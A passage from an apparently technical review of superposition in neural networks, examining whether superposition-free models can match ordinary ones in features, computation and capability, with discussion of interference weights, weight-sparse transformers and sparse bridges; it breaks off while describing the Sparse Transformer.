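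A more sensible counterpart to the pentagon gives each of the five features its own neuron and connects these neurons to the five outputs with the matrix $W^{\top}W$, which contains the dot products between the pentagon's arrows. This network gives the same outputs as the two-dimensional one, including the false reading for an inactive feature between two active ones, although none of its feature directions overlap. Setting the weights between different features to zero removes the false reading, but then the outputs no longer match. So even in this simple case we have to choose between matching the outputs and removing interference between features.

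Two networks can also produce the same outputs but work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its color. Both produce the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images together, and the other from ordinary training on the finished picture. The picture shows the output for every possible input, so the two can't differ on an untested input. But their neurons build up the picture in very different ways. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while weight changes in the trained network tend to distort the picture incoherently.

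The difference matters if someone trains the networks further. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained networks of both kinds toward a variation and back, using only part of the input range, and then measured the damage on the rest of the range. Networks organized like the bred one forgot substantially less, provided the variation suited their organization. Two models with equal outputs may therefore stop matching after further training.

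### The same features

For any finite list of features, one can specify a layer with one neuron per feature. The list determines this layer except for the order and scale of its neurons, but it doesn't determine the weights that compute the features or use them afterwards. Two models can therefore share features and still produce different outputs, as Elhage and colleagues' 40-neuron and 200-neuron networks for absolute values do with the same 100 features. Equal outputs don't guarantee shared features either, since the two skull networks have equal outputs and different internal features.

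A model meant as ground truth for testing SAEs needs to share the original's features, but a feature can be readable from a network that doesn't use it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that even random networks can make the AND of every pair of input features readable (1 if both are active, otherwise 0). For 1,000 inputs, a counterpart that had to include every readable AND would need 499,500 extra neurons to copy a network that had learned nothing. It makes more sense to require only the features that the original uses, which researchers can test by changing a feature and seeing whether the original's behavior changes.

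### The same computation

To say that two models perform the same computation, we have to choose how much detail counts. If every weight counts, models of different widths can never match. If only the outputs count, two models match whenever their outputs are equal, even if they compute them differently. A useful standard lies somewhere in between, such as requiring both models to start by sorting the input list.

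Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require a description of the algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is near 1 if resemblance can't tell the models apart and near 0 if it always can. They tried this on six hand-coded methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once, with 100 networks per method. Four methods sort the list and two count. The results showed degrees of sameness, with an average score of 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

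This test would probably understate how closely a superposition-free counterpart resembles the original, because it measures how well linear maps turn each model's activations into the other's. A linear map can compress the counterpart's activations into the original's, but it often can't undo the compression. In the earlier example of two rare features in one dimension, a ReLU decoder recovered both features, but no linear decoder could.

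*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, one can match any algorithm perfectly to any network if every possible map is allowed. Its experiments produced nearly perfect matches even for networks with random weights. Anyone who claims that two models perform the same computation therefore has to limit the maps between them, much as a test for superposition has to limit the decoders. The bridges that some researchers train between sparse and dense models also have to be limited.

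Even one network may not have a unique computation to copy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough that every candidate explanation of their behavior could be listed. Several subnetworks reproduced the same behavior, and several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network. These networks computed simple logical functions. It is hard to see why larger networks would allow fewer alternatives, though they might.

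### How many neurons the counterpart needs

The size of a counterpart depends on how many functions the original computes, as well as on how many features it stores. With one neuron per AND, a network can use

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1),$$

which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. For $n$ inputs this takes $n(n-1)/2$ neurons.

Hänni and colleagues show how to use far fewer neurons when only a few inputs are active at once. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and give it an offset of −1, so it activates when at least two of its inputs are active. They read the AND of inputs $i$ and $j$ by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

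Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each possible connection exists with probability 0.05. A typical neuron is then connected to 50 inputs and helps to compute 1,225 different ANDs. A typical pair of inputs shares 25 neurons. The reading for $i$ and $j$ behaves as follows:

- If only $i$ and $j$ are active, all their shared neurons output 1, and the reading is exactly 1.
- If $i$ and some third input $k$ are active, the shared neurons that are also connected to $k$ output 1 by mistake. These are about 5% of them, so the reading is about 0.05 instead of 0.
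- If two unrelated inputs are active, a shared neuron has to be connected to both to make a mistake, and the average reading is 0.0025.

The layer thus computes 499,500 ANDs approximately with 10,000 neurons. These are averages, and the error for an unlucky pair may be much larger. To keep every reading within an error of $\varepsilon$, the proof uses a width of order $\log^8 n/\varepsilon^2$. This grows very slowly with $n$, but Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 n$ is already about 25 billion for a million inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no further constants, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed with one neuron per AND. The theorem shows what is possible in the limit but is little guide to practical sizes.

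If the inputs are in superposition, the required width grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. For computations with many steps, Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce errors before they accumulate. A network of width $m$ can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $m^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, on almost all allowed inputs. For example, a network of width 10,000 could imitate a circuit about a million wide. Shi and colleagues note that the proof of the $m^{1.5}$ result is only a sketch.

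Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, approach the question from the other side and ask how many outputs a network can compute at most. Their argument counts tasks. Suppose one architecture has to be able to deliver $q$ outputs in any order, depending on its parameters. For ten outputs there are 3,628,800 orders, so the parameters need at least 22 bits to specify one. In general they need $\log_2(q!)$ bits, which is roughly $q \log_2 q$. A fixed number of layers with $m \times m$ weights, at a fixed number of bits per weight, provides on the order of $m^2$ bits. Therefore

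$$q = O\!\left(\frac{m^2}{\log m}\right).$$

For a width of 10,000, this is about 10 million outputs, ignoring constants. The bound does not apply to merely storing features in nearly perpendicular directions. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the bound. These networks compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs exactly, with both inputs and outputs in superposition, as long as at most two inputs are active.

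The bound concerns an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family. If it also applied to a single trained layer of width 10,000, the layer's counterpart would need at most about a thousand times as many neurons. The bound still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the specified inputs, below one half, but this version limits $q$ only to the order of $m^2$ if the outputs have no required order. Neither version limits one network with one task. For example, Hänni and colleagues' construction for superposed inputs has about $m^4$ readable ANDs at width $m$, up to logarithmic factors. Its task is always the same, so the parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute, and much of the information needed to tell them apart is in the readouts.

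A language model has to learn many facts that don't follow from any general rule, which may make it more like the architecture in the bound than like the all-pairs network. But nobody has shown this, so the bound gives only a rough idea of how large a counterpart might be.

### The compressed-computation dispute

These constructions don't show that training finds such solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have found a case where it does. They trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, and its loss was below 0.083, the loss of a network that computes half of them perfectly. This suggested that the neurons were computing the functions jointly.

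Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the design. The network embedded its 100 inputs in 1,000 dimensions using random directions, and a connection around the neurons carried the embedded inputs straight to the output. Random directions are only nearly perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons had to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues show that the task was equivalent to training the neurons alone on

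$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes the inputs.

Setting $M$ to zero removed the advantage on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term also returned to the baseline loss as soon as training continued without it. Making $M$ larger increased the advantage up to a point, and the neurons mostly worked along the 50 directions in which mixing was strongest. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network, and Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs. Still, the case against the original interpretation is strong. The 0.083 baseline was correct only for a target without mixing, so the comparison was between two different tasks.

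Networks really did share neurons among features without the mixing term once training penalized the fourth power of the errors, as described earlier. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and that each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every case they tested. Networks that handled only half the features did 26 to 28 times worse on the fourth-power loss.

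The particular combinations hardly mattered. Networks with artificial combinations, chosen to overlap little and otherwise described by only three numbers, came within about 12% of the trained network's loss. Many different compressed networks therefore correspond to the same clean network, whose 100 neurons each compute one ReLU. This is some evidence that the target is well defined, though the experimenters chose the features in this case.

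*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the dispute as being about how a trained network's results can be decoded, but the dispute was also about what counts as a fair baseline. Beating a "no superposition" baseline is evidence of superposition only if the baseline has the same target and loss function and is the best that a network without superposition can do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made some progress on the last condition by letting their baseline output a constant for the features it ignored, which lowered its loss by about 7%. Likewise, someone who finds that a superposition-free model matches an ordinary one should check that the ordinary one was well trained and that the match holds for individual features as well as on average.

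### Interference weights

Suppose we know all of a model's features and want to recover the clean model's weights. We could rewrite the ordinary model's weights as connections between features, as we did for the pentagon. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) warn that many of these connections are interference weights, which exist only because the features overlap. The pentagon's clean network needs five weights, one from each feature to its own output. The rewritten matrix has another 20, all of them interference weights.

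In the pentagon we can tell real weights from interference weights because we know the task. Olah and colleagues made a harder example with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of true connections. Some interference weights were as large as real ones, so keeping only the large weights would have given the wrong network. Testing each possible connection is also impractical, since two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion possible connections between them.

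Training the rewritten network further should in theory remove the interference weights, since they don't reduce the loss. But Olah and colleagues list several complications. The features may not be perfectly clean, in which case some interference weights slightly reduce the loss. Training may use the extra capacity to create new superposition. It may also add useful connections that the compressed model never had, which would make the model better but no longer a denoised version of the original.

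The original model may not have a separate weight for each weight in the clean model. Olah and colleagues consider two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension and must both be multiplied by 2. The original multiplies both with a single weight of 2, while the clean model has a separate weight of 2 for each. The original's weight is therefore not the sum of the clean model's two weights, which would be 4.

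### Noise or part of the model

Olah and colleagues regard interference weights as "essentially noise". When they trained two toy models from different random seeds, the real weights agreed and the interference weights were unrelated. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) supports this view. It applied a method for ranking weights by importance to their toy model, and keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them.

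However, Prieto and colleagues' work on correlated features shows that interference can also help. As a minimal example, suppose two features always occur together at strength 1, and both have the same direction with length 0.71. The matrix of connections is

$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each feature gets half of its reading from itself and half from the other, and the total is correct. If we treat the connections between the two features as interference and delete them, both readings fall from 1 to 0.5.

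Whether these connections count as interference depends on which of Olah and colleagues' two definitions one uses. The first compares the observed weights with those of an ideal model. If the ideal model only copies each feature, the connections between the two features are interference. The second measures how much the loss changes when a weight is removed, and by that measure the connections are real. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) similarly argues that the effect of an overlap between features depends on how the features are used in the data as well as on the angle between them. A connection that is harmless or useful on ordinary text could therefore cause errors on other text.

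A counterpart has to keep the interference if it is meant to give the same outputs, but should drop the harmful part if it is meant to have only the intended computation. Dropping it could matter for safety, because interference weights may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A counterpart without the harmful interference might not fail on the same inputs, and would then misrepresent the deployed model. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

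### Comparing mechanisms

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of relying on a list of features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding pieces that add up to the original weights, with the model needing only a few of them on any given input. If two models performed the same computation, we might expect to find corresponding pieces that matter on the same inputs.

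In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which reads from one direction and writes to another. A weight matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms in superposition. The final decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 were needed per token on average. Bushnaq and colleagues also report less splitting than with comparable activation-based methods.

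Bushnaq and colleagues require that one can remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, completely or partly, without changing the output much. If the needed pieces only had to reproduce the output on their own, one could build a lookup table by making up a separate piece for every training text and choosing it to give the right output. The stricter requirement rules this out because leaving in the pieces for other texts would usually spoil the result.

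The decomposition only partly meets this requirement. With all pieces switched on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the needed pieces, it was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. An adversary could do much more damage by choosing which unneeded pieces to remove. The divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful choice and 40 after 320.

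Some of this may be a weakness of the method, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. An adversary can exploit interference from circuits that are supposed to be inactive, and the researchers concede that these circuits are slightly involved in computing the output. They prefer a short description that omits these circuits and is right in almost every case. How much to omit is again a choice about the level of detail.

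Counting mechanisms also has some of the same problems as counting features. The pieces have to be grouped into complete mechanisms, and the grouping depends on a setting that Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. The weight that doubles two opposite features is a simple example, since it looks like one mechanism in the compressed model but corresponds to two in the clean model.

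## Deciding what equal capability means and which costs to hold fixed

A superposition-free model of unlimited size can store any finite list of features without overlap, but one limited to the ordinary model's width often can't. The interesting cases lie between these extremes, where the two models are matched on something else, such as the number of parameters or the arithmetic per token. Whether they count as equally capable also depends on what we measure, because two models with the same average loss can encode quite different information.

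### Equal width

At equal width, the claim is false whenever the capability needs more independent one-dimensional features than the layer has dimensions, because the layer can't give each feature its own perpendicular direction. How many features the capability needs depends on what counts as a feature. Fourteen perpendicular on-off features have 16,384 combinations, so they could tell 10,000 people apart as long as only one person comes up at a time. But if each person counts as a feature, the 10,000 features are in superposition, as in the example of the colored shapes.

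The toy networks in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* show how much performance can suffer when a model runs out of dimensions. They compress up to 10,240 sparse features into $m$ dimensions and restore them with a ReLU. In the main experiments, feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that frequencies fall faster. A training term controls superposition directly by either shrinking the feature directions or pushing their lengths toward 1.

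In the ideal case without superposition, a network represents the $m$ most common features and ignores the rest. The strength of an active feature is uniform between 0 and 2, so its square averages 4/3, and the loss is

$$L \approx \tfrac{4}{3} \sum_{i>m} p_i.$$

For a very long list of features with $\alpha$ above 1, this falls in proportion to $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$.

With strong superposition, a network represents all the features, and the loss comes mainly from their overlaps. The squares of a unit vector's $m$ coordinates sum to 1, so the squared dot product of two random unit vectors averages $1/m$. The loss therefore falls roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions, though it falls faster if $\alpha$ is above about 1.5. At $\alpha = 1.2$, halving the loss takes twice the width with strong superposition and 32 times the width with none.

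The researchers then compared this prediction with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the losses with a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of the width, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. For the Chinchilla models, from an earlier DeepMind study of scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

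They measured overlaps only in the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each token, and treated every token as a feature. The squared overlaps averaged roughly $1/m$, but random directions would give the same result. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis does not cover the intermediate layers. Depth also varies with width in these model families, and the researchers offer only a rough argument for why the loss from limited depth should shrink at a similar rate. The match in exponents is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much worse a language model of the same width would be without superposition.

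We can make a crude estimate for the head alone. Token frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is exactly proportional to $1/i$ and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 1,000 most common tokens make up about 66% of text. A head with 1,000 dimensions and one perpendicular direction per token would have no direction for the tokens that make up the other 34%.

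### Neurons or arithmetic

Elhage and colleagues expect a model with $n$ shared neurons to perform about as well as a monosemantic model with $kn$ neurons, where $k$ may be large. In the scaling toy model, $k$ varies with width. At $\alpha = 1.2$, the width needed without superposition grows as the fifth power of the width needed with it, until every feature has its own dimension. The bounds on computing with shared neurons, as far as they apply, would allow a $k$ of about a thousand at width 10,000.

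However, Elhage and colleagues argue that "neurons aren't the fundamental constraint: flops are", where flops are arithmetic operations. An ordinary model evaluates every neuron on every token, so $k$ times as many neurons require about $k$ times as much arithmetic. This would change if the model computed only the active neurons.

Suppose a neuron serves five independent features, each active on 0.1% of tokens. The neuron is then active on 0.499% of tokens. Five dedicated neurons would each be active on 0.1%, for a total of 0.5%, so the number of neuron activations would be almost the same. The small difference comes from tokens on which two of the features are active together, where the shared neuron would have suffered from interference anyway. In this ideal case there is little reason to prefer superposition. Elhage and colleagues say that their preliminary comparisons support this, but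 Shi and colleagues note that those comparisons were reported without a protocol or numbers.

Mixtures of experts come closer to this ideal than ordinary models. They divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses which experts to run on each token. With ten experts of 1,000 neurons each and one expert active per token, a layer has 10,000 neurons but does the arithmetic of 1,000, plus the router's. Elhage and colleagues predict that such models should have less superposition, because they can skip German-specific neurons on French text and so have less need to share neurons between features.

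The prediction is plausible, but skipping neurons in blocks is clumsy. A German passage from Harry Potter needs neurons for both German and Harry Potter, which may be in different experts. The extra neurons could also add to the overlap in the residual stream. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found less superposition in toy mixture-of-experts models than in dense models with equal total parameters, though the dense models had lower loss unless there were many experts.

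Skipping individual neurons would avoid the problem with blocks, but a model has to do some arithmetic to find the inactive ones. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 2 billion parameters in which a few dozen neurons per layer were active on an average token. Their software used all of the first of each MLP's three weight matrices to find the active neurons, then only the relevant parts of the other two. If MLPs do 80% of a model's arithmetic, this could save about half of the total, but the 2-billion-parameter model processed text only 20.5% faster. The actual saving is therefore still far below the ideal, although these models ran on hardware designed for dense arithmetic.

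### Nonzero parameters and training compute

Another way to add neurons without adding nonzero parameters is to give each neuron fewer connections. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* by splitting each neuron of a partly trained network into several and dividing its incoming connections among them. Each new neuron also needs outgoing connections, so the researchers removed the smallest weights until the number of nonzero parameters was the same as before.

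One task was to detect whether all four inputs were on in any of eight groups. A network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% if the split kept the groups together, and to 88.7% if it was random. Random splits help because they reduce collisions between groups. Two groups can collide in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs are connected to it. Each new neuron gets a random half of the old neuron's connections, so the chance that it gets all eight is about 1 in 256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of what it was.

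The method also helped image classifiers. A classifier with 32 neurons, split four ways, matched an ordinary one that had about 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. These networks are small, and the gains shrank as the original network got wider relative to its task. Still, the results show that a network can have less interference and perform better with the same number of nonzero parameters. *DUNE* (2026) describes a related way to split a trained neuron into one unit per concept without changing the network's behavior. Every unit keeps a connection to any input that doesn't clearly belong to particular concepts, so the number of nonzero weights can increase.

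In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did something similar with language models trained on Python code. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both its loss and its interpretability. But some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition might be advantageous even for these models.

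Matching models on nonzero parameters favors the sparse model, because the positions of its nonzero weights also carry information. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording each position takes about 11 bits, not much less than the 16 bits often used for a weight's value. Training a sparse model also takes far more compute. Gao and colleagues compute gradients for all the weights, including those they then set to zero, and estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of comparable capability. They see room for improvement but think such models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. Barez and colleagues still list the extra compute as a limitation in late 2026.

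The table summarizes how the claim changes with the budget.

| Held equal | What the superposition-free model may use more of | Where the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Nothing in the layer under test | Fails if the capability needs more independent one-dimensional features than dimensions |
| Total parameters | Neurons with fewer connections, or separate experts | Open; toy mixtures of experts reduce superposition but often have higher loss |
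| Nonzero parameters | Width, and memory for positions | Promising for reducing superposition in small models; complete removal is open |
| Arithmetic per token | Neurons that the model usually skips, and memory to store them | Plausible in the ideal case, open for real language models |
| Training compute | Stored parameters | Far from met by current weight-sparse models |
| Memory | Arithmetic per token | Open; a neuron for a rare feature takes up space even when it is inactive |
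| Nothing | Everything | Possible in principle for any finite list of features |

The right budget depends on the purpose. A model that researchers use as ground truth could cost 1,000 times as much to train as an ordinary one and still be worth having. For a model meant to replace a commercial system, arithmetic per token and memory matter much more.

### Why a small reduction tells us little about removal

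Elhage and colleagues' argument that slightly reducing superposition should barely increase the loss does not depend much on the budget. But it relies only on the slope of the loss being zero where training settles, so it does not cover removing superposition completely, which means moving a long way from that point.

We can see the difference in the earlier example of two features that share one dimension, each active 5% of the time. Let the first feature's direction have length 1, and let the second's point the opposite way with length $\sqrt{u}$. Then $u$ measures how much the second feature overlaps with the first, and at $u = 0$ the network has dropped the second feature. If the network reads each feature with a dot product and a ReLU, the total squared error is

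$$E(u) = 0.0475\,(1-u)^2 + 0.0025\,(1+u).$$

The first term covers inputs on which only the second feature is active, and the network reads that feature as $u$ instead of 1. The second covers inputs on which both are active. The error is lowest at $u \approx 0.97$, where it is about 0.005. Reducing $u$ by 1% raises the error by only 0.1%, and reducing it by 10% raises the error by 9%. Reducing $u$ to zero raises the error tenfold, to 0.05.

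Even the 1% reduction, which barely changes the average error, lowers the first feature's error by 0.000024 and raises the second's by 0.000029. In a language model, a reduction in superposition that barely changes the average error could likewise help common features and harm rare ones.

Cetin and colleagues provide a partial test at a realistic scale, because they used an L1 penalty on neuron activations, the method Elhage and colleagues had suggested. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had 5,632 neurons per layer, of which 911 were active on average without the penalty. A mild penalty reduced this to fewer than 30. For penalties up to a certain strength, accuracy on seven standard tasks hardly changed and the loss stayed within 2% of the original. Performance began to decline when fewer than 0.5% of neurons (about 28 per layer) were active.

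This shows that models can tolerate much sparser activations, but Cetin and colleagues wanted faster models and did not measure superposition. Sparser activations need not mean less superposition, as Bricken and colleagues found when their neurons remained polysemantic with only one active at a time. A 2% increase in loss also may not be negligible.

### What average loss misses

Suppose a model loses 10,000 features, each of which is active on one token in ten million and improves the prediction there by 2 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms.) Losing 2 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 7.4, for example from 74% to 10%, so the model has more or less forgotten whatever the feature stood for. Yet the average loss rises by only

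$$10{,}000 \times 10^{-7} \times 2 = 0.002 \text{ nats}.$$

For a model with an average loss of 2.5 nats, a 2% increase is 0.05 nats, which would be enough to hide the absence of 250,000 such features. The average loss could even stay the same if the model got slightly better at predicting common words.

This is a serious weakness here because a superposition-free model is most likely to lose rare features. In the scaling toy model, a network without superposition represents common features perfectly and rare ones not at all, while a network with strong superposition makes small errors on all of them. With suitable widths, the two networks could have the same average loss.

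Training for average loss also puts little pressure on a model to keep rare features if each needs its own neuron. In a model whose residual stream has 4,000 dimensions, a fully connected neuron has about 8,000 weights. Neurons for the 10,000 features would take 80 million weights and reduce the loss by 0.002 nats. Those weights could probably reduce the average loss more if used for something else.

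Matching average loss is therefore only a first step toward showing equal capability. Gao and colleagues define capability as loss on the training distribution, but they also checked individual tokens and found that largely the same tokens were hard for their dense and sparse models. This is reassuring about common tokens, but it is little evidence about features that occur once in ten million tokens, because a sample of ten million tokens would miss about 37% of those features entirely.

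### What to measure as well

Rare knowledge needs its own test, with questions that the ordinary model answers correctly about obscure people, places and facts. The results should be broken down by how often each fact occurs in the training data, since in a single score, correct answers about common facts would again hide wrong answers about rare ones.

When researchers know the features, they can measure the error on each one, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did for their 100 functions. To do the same in a language model, they would need a feature list that doesn't come from the superposition-free model.

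Downstream tasks can reveal other differences. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* warns that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in reasoning or in their response to reinforcement learning. Standard tasks may be too coarse to detect such differences. At 1.5 billion parameters, Cetin and colleagues' sparse and ordinary models averaged 46.2% and 46.4% on the seven tasks, which mostly test logic and reasoning. Scores this close are good evidence that the two models are similar in those abilities, but not that they know the same obscure facts.

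The superposition-free model may be more robust. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, vulnerability to small adversarial changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) in which a small classifier had as many dimensions as classes. Its learned directions became perpendicular, and all 1,000 attacks failed. The experiment removed superposition by adding width, so it doesn't show what would happen at equal width. Evidence from larger networks is mixed.

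If the superposition-free model turns out to be more robust, it could still replace the ordinary model, since a replacement only has to be at least as good.

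## Judging the models built so far

Researchers have trained several kinds of model that they say have less superposition than usual. For language models, though, they have mostly measured something easier to quantify than superposition, such as how well a short description predicts a neuron's activity.

An early attempt, softmax linear units (2022), changed the activation function in a transformer's MLPs so that strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Its designers warned that reduced activations can hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them, according to *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026).

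### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse models to complete Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of width 2,048. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and kept fewer weights over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. A neuron can then read from only a few of the stream's dimensions, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them.

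Some of the prediction bypasses the sparse weights. The models contain a dense table, with one entry for each pair of tokens (about 4 million), that adjusts the prediction using only the current token. Gao and colleagues added it so that the sparse weights would not have to memorize which tokens commonly follow which.

They measured interpretability with 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of units and the connections between them, that still solved the task when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable loss on the training distribution.

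The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, a second neuron distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention unit copies the result to the end of the string. In another task, the model tells whether it is inside a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit description is correct, and modest evidence that dense models solve the task in a similar way.

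However, circuit size is an indirect measure of superposition. A unit in the quotation-mark circuit could also serve an unrelated function in code that the task never includes. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. When Gao and colleagues checked the units on the whole training distribution, some were exactly monosemantic and others were not. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that another training method concentrated circuits without making neurons more monosemantic.

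The search for small circuits can hide superposition. In the bracket circuit, two attention layers write to the same dimension of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues deleted the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first layer's to compensate. This would hide superposition if the second layer were writing a different feature there. To check, they replaced its contribution with a linear function of the first layer's. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. So the second layer's contribution was mostly redundant, though perhaps not completely.

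The strength of that dimension represents how deeply the list is nested, with different levels for no list, a single list and a nested one. The dimension could count as one feature with three values or as several features that share a direction, which also raises the question of what form a feature may take. Gao and colleagues tried replacing every unit in their circuits with an on-off switch, and this often worked, but not always.

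The concepts that remained spread across several units may also indicate that the models are too narrow. The researchers point out that the models' widths are in the thousands, while SAE dictionaries can have millions of latents. Without a list of features, nobody can say how much superposition is left.

The 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute that these models need is partly due to hardware. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its circuits for dense matrix multiplication and about 60 trillion elsewhere. Computations with scattered nonzero weights generally can't run on the faster circuits. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters also remains difficult.

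### Bridges to a dense model

Equal loss does not make a sparse model the counterpart of any particular dense model, because two models trained separately may learn different features. Gao and colleagues tried to fix this by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. There is one bridge before each attention block and each MLP. If $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse activations at point $i$, the bridge consists of two maps trained so that

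$$f_i(h_i^d) \approx h_i^s, \qquad g_i(h_i^s) \approx h_i^d.$$

The map $f_i$ is linear, followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, and $g_i$ is linear.

Training adds three terms to the usual loss. The first penalizes errors in the translation. For the second, the dense model runs up to point $i$, the bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining blocks. Training penalizes any difference between the resulting prediction and the dense model's own. The third term does the same, but starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to choose which model runs each block, but training covers only the mixtures that switch models once.

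This restriction on the maps matters because unrestricted maps can match almost any two networks. But Gao and colleagues note that each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's residual activations. The sparse model's width therefore serves as the dictionary size. If the model is too narrow, it could presumably merge features or omit them, as a small dictionary does.

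The researchers tested the bridges by changing one unit at a time in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. First, they took a unit that distinguishes the two kinds of quotation mark and shifted it from "double" toward "single". The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. Second, in code ending in "return True", they shifted a unit toward the value it has after "while True". This made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, as Python requires after "while True", but the effect was weaker.

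So at least some units in a sparse model correspond to directions that a dense model uses. But two hand-picked units can't show that every feature of the dense model has a counterpart. A low average translation error wouldn't show this either, because rare features contribute little to the average. Still, bridges are the most direct attempt so far to make a sparser version of a given language model, rather than a different sparse model that performs equally well.

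### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their Sparse Transformer has five layers and a residual stream of width 256, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big),$$

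where TopK keeps the $K$ strongest neurons and sets the others to zero. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, and no more than eight of them are active on any token.

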